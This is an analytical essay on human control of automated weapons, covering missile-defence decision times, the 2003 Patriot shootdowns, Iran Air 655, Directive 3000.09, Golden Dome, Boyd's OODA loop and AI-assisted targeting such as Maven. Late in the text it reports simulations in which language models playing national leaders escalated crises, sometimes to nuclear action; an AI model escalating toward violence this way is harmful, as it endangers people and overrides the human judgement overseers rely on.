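Computers do most of the detecting and tracking in modern systems, so the debate over human control is mainly about classification and the decision to fire. These are hard to separate in practice, because a person who approves a shot at "a missile" has often accepted a classification that a computer made a few seconds earlier.

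### A sea-skimming missile

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see such a missile is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea can see a missile flying at 5 metres when it is 27.6 km away.

Suppose the radar and computer need 10 seconds to form a track and classify it. The ship has to hit the missile at least 2 km away to avoid the debris, and its interceptors average 500 metres a second, so they take 4 seconds to fly that far. These invented figures illustrate how quickly time runs out.

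A supersonic missile flying at 750 metres a second reaches the 2 km line after 34 seconds. The computer takes 10 of those seconds and the interceptor takes 4, which leaves 20 seconds for a person.

A captain who wants time for a second shot has to fire the first one earlier. If assessing the first shot takes 5 seconds and the second interceptor needs another 4, the first interceptor must meet the missile 8.75 km from the ship, 9 seconds before the missile would reach the 2 km line. The interceptor takes 17.5 seconds to fly that far, so it would have to launch 7.6 seconds after the missile appeared, before the computer had finished classifying the missile.

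| | Subsonic missile (300 m/s) | Supersonic missile (750 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from appearance to impact | 92 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Left for a person, with one shot | 71 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Left for a person, with time for a second shot | 57 seconds | none |

An alert operator can press a button within 20 seconds and might notice an obvious mistake, but has no time to check with another ship. If four missiles arrive together, the operator has 5 seconds for each.

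A higher radar gives the crew much more time. An aircraft with a radar 3,000 metres above the ship could detect the same missile 235 km away, more than five minutes before impact. The time available therefore depends partly on what a navy is willing to buy, although the aircraft has to be in the air at the right moment. Low flight also causes problems on land. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reported that the US Army's Patriot batteries could not handle low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles.

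### Patriot, Aegis and close-in guns

The other way to save time is to make part of the decision before the attack. Most air-defence systems therefore have several modes, and the commander chooses among them according to the threat. The table simplifies the modes of three American systems. Patriot is a truck-mounted system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles on Navy cruisers and destroyers. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence.

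| System and mode | Who starts the firing | What operators can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | An operator | Any launch, by withholding the command |
| Patriot, automatic | The computer | A launch, if they step in quickly enough |
| Aegis, manual or semi-automatic | An operator | Any launch, by withholding the command |
| Aegis, fully automatic | The computer, against targets that meet preset conditions | Further launches, by switching off the mode or inhibiting fire |
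| Phalanx, manual | An operator | Any burst, by withholding the command |
| Phalanx, automatic | The gun's own computer | The gun, but rarely before its first rounds |

In the fully automatic Aegis mode, the captain approves conditions such as speed, altitude and direction in advance, and the computer applies them later. The captain still makes a decision, but about a type of target and without seeing the particular one. This works well if nothing else in the area meets those conditions.

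Stopping a missile is harder after launch. After the order "cease fire", American air-defence crews launch nothing more at the target but let missiles already in flight continue. After "hold fire", they also try to stop the missiles in flight, if the system allows it. An interceptor that averages 1 km a second reaches a target 20 km away in 20 seconds, so whoever gives the order has less than 20 seconds to recognise a mistake and act on it.

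Phalanx allows even less time, because the gun reaches about 1.5 km, which the supersonic missile covers in 2 seconds. The crew exercise real control when they decide whether to leave the gun in automatic mode. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit *Missouri*.

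### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery fired on a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. British investigators found that the battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working, and the battery had no data link to its headquarters to check the track. The Patriot crew thought a missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to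 fire.

The crew had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The investigators thought the Tornado's path would probably have changed its classification if the crew had waited a little longer. But waiting is not obviously the cautious choice for people who believe a missile is about to hit them.

Days later, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to a later reconstruction by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the Patriot system had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without meaning to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers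 were ready.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated all three incidents. Its report is classified, but the published summary does not blame the crews alone. According to SpaceNews, the board found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. Identification equipment also performed poorly, and nobody could combine data from Patriot's radar with data from other battlefield sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

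The Army had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in the Iraq war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine ballistic missiles. Suppose that every flight passed within range of a Patriot radar, and that Patriot recognised every real missile but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would then report about 4 false missiles and 9 real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, less than half of one per cent would be wrong. An automatic mode that makes sense in the second war is therefore reckless in the first, even though the equipment is equally accurate in both.

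John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with long experience of Patriot, attributes the loss of both aircraft to a complex mix of human and machine failures, in work summarised by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). That seems right, since a better classifier might have saved them, but so might a working link to headquarters or a crew with more practice in questioning what the screen showed.

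### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, climbing in a civil air corridor. Seven minutes after take-off, *Vincennes* fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

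The ship's crew had decided that the airliner was an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. One operator reported that it had answered an IFF query with a military code. He had probably left the query aimed at the airport after the airliner flew on, and picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Other crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker might.

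Investigators found from the Aegis recordings, however, that the airliner had climbed steadily since take-off, was at about 12,000 feet when *Vincennes* fired, and had been sending a civil code. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings, but some of them went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was also manoeuvring hard and shooting at the gunboats. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress and the first mistaken report led crew members to distort later information to fit the attack they expected. It called this "scenario fulfillment".

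The data were largely right, but the equipment was still partly at fault. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude. Crew members had to read it from small numerical displays, which showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. *Machine Failing* (2024) treats the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases together as examples of how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. The comparison is useful because poor displays or poor information misled people in both cases, although one is easily classed as human error and the other as machine error.

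### Adding or removing human approval

Another layer of approval would probably not have saved Flight 655. Rogers had told his superior that he intended to engage the aircraft, and the superior agreed, relying on the ship's own mistaken report. A second approver helps only if they have different information. The nearby frigate USS *Sides* had a separate view of the airliner, and its captain did not consider it a threat, but nobody on *Vincennes* used that assessment.

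A computer acting without human operators might also have fired, depending on how strict its rules were. It would have used the correct altitude, but it would still have needed a rule for an aircraft that takes off from an Iranian military airfield, flies towards a warship and ignores its warnings.

A more promising idea is to have software check the crew's reports against the sensor data. It could warn the captain when someone reports that an aircraft is descending while its track shows it climbing. This would take no time away from the decision. It would not have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the computer had misclassified the aircraft. That crew needed information from outside the battery, such as another radar's track or a list of returning flights.

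The greater human role that the board called for would also not prevent every mistaken engagement. In the Tornado case, people could have rejected the classification but accepted it. Requiring a separate command to fire would probably have made a difference for the F/A-18, since the officer had not meant to shoot. With only nine ballistic missiles in the whole campaign, the Army could reasonably have required a separate command most of the time.

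Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter, but not in close combat on the ground. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised it to fire after reports from radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team agreed. The fire wounded two Rangers. The incident shows that reports can agree and still be wrong, but Ramos overstates the contrast between ground and air. The airspace over the Gulf and Iraq was orderly enough for airliners and returning bombers to follow planned routes, yet American crews shot down three aircraft there by mistake.

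### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. What is appropriate can vary, so the standard can cover both a Phalanx gun and a drone that hunts for tanks, but the phrase alone does not establish whether 20 seconds of supervision is enough.

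Some of the other requirements are more definite. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. It must also undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and the armed services must train operators to understand its limits.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before use. They check that people can exercise enough judgment, that the design accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the software, the mission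 or the intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process when the military need is urgent.

An air or missile defence weapon is exempt from the senior review if operators supervise it and it engages "materiel targets" in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. It may protect crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, or fixed installations with people in them, even from a distance over a network. A separate exemption covers the defence of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Exempt weapons must still comply with the general standard of judgment, the testing rules and the law of war.

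The exemption makes sense for a ship under attack by supersonic missiles, because requiring approval of each shot might leave it defenceless. But "materiel" means equipment, and the directive does not explain how the exemption applies to aircraft with people aboard. The mistakes of 1988 and 2003 all involved such aircraft. The case for automatic fire is much stronger when the target is clearly a missile than when it might be an aircraft.

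The directive does not ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the 2023 version "a clarification, not a major change" from the 2012 original. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted a treaty with prohibitions instead, and asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has operated armed drones.

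### The 2026 dispute over definitions

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also pushes for faster AI adoption in general. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text was apparently still in force.

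The order started an argument about what the existing directive means. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the policy did not require this or use the phrase. The 2023 text does not use the phrase either, and it expressly provides for weapons that choose their own targets.

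The official may have meant that a person always switches the weapon on and remains responsible for it, which is defensible. But the statement would usually be understood to mean that a person authorises each engagement, which is not true of a Phalanx in automatic mode. The difference matters if Congress or the public takes the statement as a promise.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the definition of a weapon system should cover not only drones and missiles but also software, which can now combine sensor data, choose targets and assign weapons to them. This would suit missile defence, because in a network of radars and launchers the important choice may come from the program that assigns targets, while each launcher just carries out its assignment. But CSIS would include any software agent "whose actions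 can lead to a kill", which could cover many planning tools and overwhelm reviewers. Tan's July article in Just Security favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more concrete in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also put the directive's review process into law and give the Pentagon's operational testing office a large role in checking these weapons, although the proposed budget would cut that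 office's funding by two-thirds.

Those records would be particularly useful in missile defence. Investigators could reconstruct the last minutes of Flight 655 because Aegis had recorded what its radar measured. The draft still does not define how much judgment is appropriate or how many seconds a supervisor needs.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, worried that the Pentagon would change its policy too fast and take people out of decisions to kill. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the policy's 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write people's central role into law.

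### Golden Dome and the first three minutes

The US plan for a national missile shield, Golden Dome, would make the time problem worse. The project, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is to include interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile in its *boost phase*, the start of its flight, when its engines are still burning. The missile is easy to see at that stage because of its hot exhaust, and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, but the boost phase may last only three minutes.

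If a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and satellites need 40 seconds to detect the launch and estimate the missile's path, 140 seconds remain for the decision and the interceptor's flight. An interceptor that averages 4 km a second loses 4 km of reach for every second someone spends deciding.

| Time to decide | Interceptor's reach | Satellites needed, relative to no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 560 km | 1 |
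| 30 seconds | 440 km | 1.6 |
| 60 seconds | 320 km | 3.1 |

The number of satellites needed grows quickly with decision time because the area each one covers shrinks with the square of its reach. If 1,000 satellites were enough with no delay, a one-minute human decision would require about 3,000. Leaving time for a person to decide is therefore possible, but it could be one of the most expensive features of the system, and there would be constant pressure to remove it.

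A false alarm could also be serious. In its first minute, another country's satellite launch may look much like a missile attack, and shooting down a peaceful rocket over its owner's territory could start a conflict. Such a mistake would do far less harm than launching nuclear weapons on a false warning, but in a crisis between nuclear powers it could lead to a nuclear launch.

Orbital interceptors may not qualify for the directive's exemption. The attack would be time-critical, but a shield over a whole country is hard to describe as "local defense". If the exemption does not apply and the interceptors can fire without an operator's command, they should go through the full senior review.

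The Pentagon official's general assurance about people in the loop did not mention Golden Dome. Taken literally, it would require someone to authorise each interception within seconds. A commander could instead authorise automatic fire in advance, for instance against any launch from certain missile fields during a crisis, and then watch for mistakes. The commander would then be on the loop, with perhaps a minute or two to recognise a wrong target and a working way to call off an interceptor already in flight.

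## The military aim of deciding faster than the opponent

In missile defence, defenders must decide before an incoming weapon arrives. Armed forces also try to decide quickly when nobody has fired at them, because they hope to act before the opponent is ready. American officers usually explain this aim with the ideas of John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot who helped design the F-15 and F-16 and retired as a colonel in 1975.

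### Boyd's decision cycle

Boyd spent his retirement studying military history and presented his conclusions in briefings that could total 15 hours. He published very little, so the best record of his ideas is *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of his 1987 slides.

The idea began with dogfights. A fighter that can gain speed, lose speed and turn more quickly than its opponent can start a new manoeuvre before the opponent has adjusted to the last one. Boyd extended this to war in general. Each side repeats a cycle called the OODA loop, in which it observes the situation, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. If one side gets "inside" the other's loop, the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Boyd wanted this to confuse opponents until they reacted too much or too little.

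Boyd's method was to slow the opponent's decisions as well as speed up one's own, for example by distorting what the opponent could observe. Good decoys may therefore gain an army as much time as faster computers.

Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop". People interpret what they see through their culture, inherited traits and experience, and that interpretation affects what they look for next. The crew of USS *Vincennes* had the wrong orientation even though their displays showed the airliner's correct altitude.

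Most diagrams of the OODA loop show four steps in a circle. Boyd was still describing a simple sequence in 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog devoted to his work. His more complicated sketch dates from June 1995. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, on the same blog, describes this sketch as having orientation at the centre and paths that the circle leaves out.

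Two of these paths carry what Boyd called "implicit guidance and control". One runs from orientation to observation, because how people understand a situation affects where they look. The other runs from orientation straight to action and skips the decision step, as when an experienced driver brakes without weighing alternatives. Decisions and actions also feed back into observation. Boyd labelled a decision a "hypothesis" and an action a "test", so people should learn from each action whether they have understood the situation.

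In this version of the loop, people can act quickly because they have trained together and need few messages to understand one another. After failures such as the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, the Pentagon wanted more sensors and computers, all tied into "one giant, fully informed, fully capable" command system. Boyd disliked this response. He also warned that rapid and varied action without a common purpose and individual initiative ends in chaos on one's own side.

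### From manoeuvre warfare to JADC2

The Marine Corps adopted Boyd's ideas most fully. *An Alternate Portrait of Ruin* (Holm, 2021), a study by an Army officer, finds that the Marines' 1989 manual borrowed significantly from him. The current edition, *Warfighting*, describes *manoeuvre warfare* as an attempt to use rapid, unexpected actions to shatter an enemy's ability to fight as a coordinated whole, instead of destroying its forces piece by piece. Marines are to keep up a faster tempo than the enemy. But the manual also warns against trying to use technology to take people out of waging war.

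Boyd's influence on the Army is less clear. Its AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and 1986 aimed to counter a Soviet offensive with attacks throughout the depth of the battlefield, according to the U.S. Army's *AirLand battle emerges*. Holm finds many of Boyd's themes in the doctrine's manuals but not the OODA loop, and notes that Boyd and the Army's writers had read many of the same sources.

In the mid-1990s, American and NATO planners began trying to gain speed by sharing data, an approach called "network-centric warfare". Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces a line from Boyd through this approach to today's use of AI. The largest American project of this kind, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), is meant to connect the sensors of all the armed services in a single network.

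The Pentagon wanted the Joint All-Domain Command and Control system because officials thought future wars might require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). Commanders normally planned air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead. Officials compared the system to Uber because its software would match a target with the most suitable weapon, much as the app matches a passenger with a driver. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to speed up both information sharing and decisions "dramatically", C4ISRNET (2022) reported.

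The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) promises the ability to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". JADC2 has three functions, which correspond roughly to Boyd's four steps.

| Boyd's step | JADC2 function | What the technology is for |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Sense | Collecting and sharing data from every service and from allies |
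| Orient | Make sense | Combining the data and predicting what an opponent will do |
| Decide | Act | Helping commanders to plan and choose |
| Act | Act | Sending out orders quickly and securely |

The strategy contains some of what Boyd favoured and some of what he opposed. It would train junior commanders to act on a senior commander's intent when communications fail or there is no time to ask. But it invests mainly in the network of sensors and computers, and it gives AI a large part in making sense of the data, the step Boyd thought mattered most.

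The project has since grown to include allies. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that in 2025, three years after the strategy appeared, the US Government Accountability Office recommended a framework to guide the project's investments and measure its progress.

### The case for speed

The argument for giving people a smaller or earlier part in decisions has four steps:

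1. The side with the faster decision cycle gains an advantage.
2. Machines can greatly shorten observing and orienting.
3. The human decision then becomes the slowest step.
4. People should therefore spend less time on each decision, or make it earlier.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues that events on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks now move too fast for unaided human thought, and that commanders need ways of "exercising human authority at machine speed".

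### When being faster helps

Suppose an artillery battery moves every 30 minutes, and its enemy needs 45 minutes to find it, approve a strike and fire. The shells land on empty ground. If the enemy cuts the 45 minutes to 25, the shells hit the battery. The *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* describes this sort of advantage, in which a consistently faster side is already doing something else by the time the slower side acts.

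In the same example, the enemy needs 45 minutes, so the battery gains nothing more by moving every 20 minutes, and its crew gets less rest.

Boyd's followers are among the strongest critics of speed for its own sake. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes two hypothetical opponents, A and B. B has the faster loop but misjudges the situation and acts in a way that helps A. By Boyd's standard, A is quicker because A controls how events unfold. An advocate of speed can reply that a faster loop gives B more chances to recover. The post allows that this might work if A fails to press the advantage, but B has to notice the mistake first.

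Logistics often limits a unit's speed as well. *Being Faster*, a chapter from the U.S. Marine Corps' tactics manual, includes repair work in its account of speed, counting a team that fixes a vehicle overnight as faster than one that needs two days. Suppose a unit takes 70 minutes to plan each attack and 12 hours to rearm. If software cuts the planning to 15 minutes, the whole cycle falls from 790 minutes to 735, a saving of only 7%, and the unit would gain more from extra trucks to speed up rearming.

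Political approval can take even longer. If an allied government needs two days to approve a cross-border attack, saving an hour at headquarters changes very little. Annett acknowledges that AI can speed up commitments in ways that "compress opportunities for political intervention". For example, a headquarters that strikes within 15 minutes may destroy a target while diplomats are still arranging a ceasefire.

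Faster decisions still help when the decision is delaying action and the target or opportunity will not last. A mobile missile launcher, for example, may drive away in half an hour, regardless of how long logistics and diplomacy take.

### What machines do to orientation

Machines clearly shorten observation. White (2026), deputy director of the US Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which combines data from its radar, cameras and radio links into one picture on the pilot's visor. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing intelligence with AI, searches large streams of sensor data for targets faster than any analyst could.

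Whether they shorten orientation is less certain. White describes observing and orienting as merging into a single step of "recognition". In a reply published with the article, a reader objects that such a picture is only better observation and may bypass orientation. The reader points to the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how experienced people make fast decisions. They recognise familiar patterns, but they also notice when something they expected is missing, imagine how a plan could fail and build an explanation of what is happening. Software that classifies objects mainly automates the recognition of familiar patterns.

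Raska's related worry is that, although a model trained on past data may interpret events faster, several such models of uneven reliability could leave commanders in a "digital fog of war", in which they no longer know what is happening.

People also misinterpret situations under stress, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did, and computers do not suffer from stress. A machine's interpretation is probably better than a tired officer's when the situation resembles those in its training data, but a capable opponent will try to create unfamiliar ones. Boyd's method was to make the enemy misunderstand the situation, and a model that nobody can retrain during the battle is an obvious target for this.

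### When human review becomes the slowest step

Suppose a headquarters needs 60 minutes to analyse a possible target, and an officer then takes 10 minutes to review the result. The review is 14% of the total time. If software cuts the analysis to 5 minutes and the review still takes 10, the review's share rises to 67%.

| | Before | With faster analysis | With review also cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
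| Human review | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Whole cycle | 70 minutes | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Review's share | 14% | 67% | 17% |

The officer works as fast as before but now looks like the cause of the delay. Cutting the review to one minute would have shortened the cycle by only 13% when the analysis was slow, but shortens it by 60% once the analysis is fast. Anyone whose job is to speed up the cycle will therefore try to shorten the review next.

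A queue adds to the pressure. If the software produces a case every 5 minutes and the officer needs 10 minutes to review each one, about 48 cases are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, enough to fill another shift. The headquarters can appoint a second officer, drop some cases or shorten the reviews. Shortening the reviews requires no extra spending, and the officer may start doing it without an order.

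So the arithmetic in the third step of the argument is correct for this example, but it does not follow that a ten-minute review is too long. If the opponent still needs 70 minutes, the headquarters is already more than four times as fast. It could triple the review to 30 minutes and finish the cycle in 35, half the opponent's time.

The same is true if the deadline comes from the target. Suppose a launcher will stay where it is for 40 minutes. The old 70-minute cycle would always miss it. If analysis takes 5 minutes, the officer can take up to 30 minutes to decide and leave 5 for the strike. The officer can use the time saved by a machine to get a second opinion, call another headquarters or look again at the building next door. Advocates of AI in targeting could emphasize this benefit much more, but a headquarters that judges itself by the length of its cycle will record the extra review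 as worse performance.

A trained crew can respond to a familiar problem within seconds by taking Boyd's direct path from orientation to action. People tend to need longer when something does not match what they expect, which is also when a review is most likely to catch an error.

### Deciding in advance

White thinks the decision step is already disappearing from some systems. In what White calls "predict-act", software predicts what will happen, calculates a confidence level for the prediction, and acts automatically if that level passes a threshold. A person chooses the threshold and the other conditions beforehand. The automatic mode of the Aegis air-defence system works in much the same way.

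The JADC2 strategy also moves some decisions earlier by having people give permission before an event occurs. According to the strategy, AI will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". These could let a machine fire by itself, but they could equally let a captain order a strike without calling a general.

People who decide early have time to reflect, consult lawyers and test the rules against past cases. But the conditions they expected may not match the ones that arise, as with the Patriot batteries in 2003. Annett proposes shifting control between people and machines as the pace, uncertainty and risk of escalation change. That sounds sensible, but it requires someone to recognise in time that the situation has changed.

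A faster system can also do far more damage before anyone corrects a mistake. Suppose a database wrongly lists a type of civilian lorry as a rocket launcher, and reports from the ground take ten hours to reveal the error. In that time, a headquarters that handles one target at a time could make about 9 strikes with a 70-minute cycle, 40 with a 15-minute cycle, and 120 with no human review, though not all of them would hit lorries.

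The feedback in Boyd's diagram matters here. *Command and Control*, a U.S. Marine Corps manual, treats control itself as feedback about the effects of an action. A headquarters that begins its next 39 attacks before it knows what the first one hit is not learning from its actions, however quickly it repeats the cycle. According to the manual, only a computer can guide a missile in flight, but tactics and strategy should be left to experienced people.

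White's main example of fast failure is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out roughly a trillion dollars within minutes. White fears a "flash war", in which one side's system misreads a sensor fault and acts, and the other side's system responds before any leader knows there is a crisis. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because most of the market's losses reversed within the hour and exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades, while nobody can cancel a missile strike that has already happened.

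Some experiments suggest that software might escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes in sudden and hard-to-predict ways, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. These were general-purpose models in invented crises, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the results are a reason to test a military system before using it, but they don't predict what it would do.

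White proposes several safeguards. When a system is uncertain, it should hold back or take a defensive posture by default. Commanders should have specialists try to fool their own systems, and staff should sometimes reconstruct a machine's plan by hand to keep the skill. Commanders should also demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis and accept less certainty in urgent defence.

The confidence level is the weakest of these protections. A system's confidence comes from its training data, and an enemy designs decoys to produce the readings that make the system confident. A good decoy can therefore score above the required level, for example 99.5% against a threshold of 99%.

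### If the opponent automates first

Advocates of speed also accept these risks because, if China or Russia removes human review and the United States does not, American forces may lose before they benefit from careful decisions. Raska lists the rivalry between these three countries among the causes of the current race for military AI, and White notes that many strategists consider finishing second unacceptable.

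The worry is reasonable, but the gain from a shorter review may not last. Suppose both sides have a 15-minute cycle that includes a 10-minute review, and one side cuts its review to one minute, which shortens its cycle to 6 minutes. Once the other side does the same, neither is faster, and both have one-minute reviews and the mistakes that come with them.

Both sides would be better off if they agreed to keep the longer reviews, but each would find it hard to check that the other was complying. Inspectors can count missiles and measure radiation from warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable measurement, and a government could remove an approval step from its software overnight. They argue for more research on verification and discuss *confidence-building measures*, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

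A country can reduce the pressure to decide quickly without any agreement. Forces that are dispersed, hidden or well protected can survive an opponent's first move, so their commanders have less reason to hurry. A country can also try to save time in other parts of its cycle, such as the 12 hours of rearming. Neither measure helps a ship with a missile 20 seconds away. A country that is losing battles because its reviews are too slow will probably shorten them, whatever the long-term risks.

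### Imposed and chosen time pressure

The speed and distance of an incoming missile impose a deadline on the crew, who will suffer the harm if they do nothing. When a commander hurries a strike to stay ahead of the enemy, the time pressure is at least partly chosen. Waiting may mean losing a fleeting chance to attack, but the commander can often accept that loss. Advocates of faster decisions often treat these two situations as the same kind of problem.

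The formula for acting on an uncertain warning shows why this matters. For a ship's crew, the threshold was about 50% when either mistake would do equal harm. If a mistaken strike on a house would do ten times as much harm as letting a suspected enemy commander go for the day, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. White's advice to demand more certainty in a crisis than in urgent defence follows the same logic. The commander considering the strike also has time to look again, which the ship's crew does not.

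Time pressure can be imposed on an attacker as well as a defender. An artillery battery that is shelling a town every few minutes imposes it on anyone trying to stop the shelling, even though stopping it means attacking. There is usually no such pressure to attack a bridge that will still be there tomorrow. A side that chooses to act quickly can also impose time pressure on its opponent, as Boyd intended.

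Militaries also leave people out of decisions for reasons other than speed. Some drones in Ukraine finish their attacks automatically because jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and a faster human decision would not solve that problem.

When time pressure is imposed from outside, approval in advance may be the only workable form of human control, and narrow conditions on that approval can limit mistakes. When a military chooses the pressure itself, the people who want a shorter review should have to say what they would lose by waiting. "The launcher will leave in 12 minutes" is a good answer, and an officer can check it. A target number of strikes per day is a much weaker answer, because headquarters set it and can change it.

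## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The campaign moved fast, even though many of the targets were fixed sites, such as command posts and factories, that would still have been there the next day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

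US forces used the Maven Smart System, software that searches intelligence for possible targets and suggests how to attack them. Commanders say that people made the final decisions to fire, which would put a human in the loop. Their degree of control depends on how long they had for each target and what they could check, but the Pentagon has not published either.

### What Maven does at each step

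Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that analysts at that time spent 16-hour days in front of video feeds (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Palantir has since turned the project into a system that covers the whole *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The table shows a simplified division of work.

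| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches drone and satellite images, radar signals and communications | Check what the software has found |
| Identify | Combines the sources into one picture | Judge what the object is and who uses it |
| Prioritise | Sorts possible targets by type and ranks them | Review the list, with advice from lawyers |
| Plan | Suggests a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack | Choose among the options |
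| Strike | Passes on the chosen plan | Approve the attack and carry it out |
| Assess | Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list | Decide whether to attack again |

In late 2024, Maven began using Anthropic's language model, Claude. Commanders can ask the combined system for a list of missile batteries, for example, in order of importance, and can get a new list within minutes after a strike, according to Klare.

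The commander formally approves a strike near the end of this chain. By then, a person or software has already identified a building as a naval headquarters and ranked it above other buildings on the list. The commander can refuse to strike it, but would need a reason to doubt the label.

American doctrine requires commanders to decide whether to strike, but it does not require target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A commander can therefore approve a strike without a fresh check of that intelligence.

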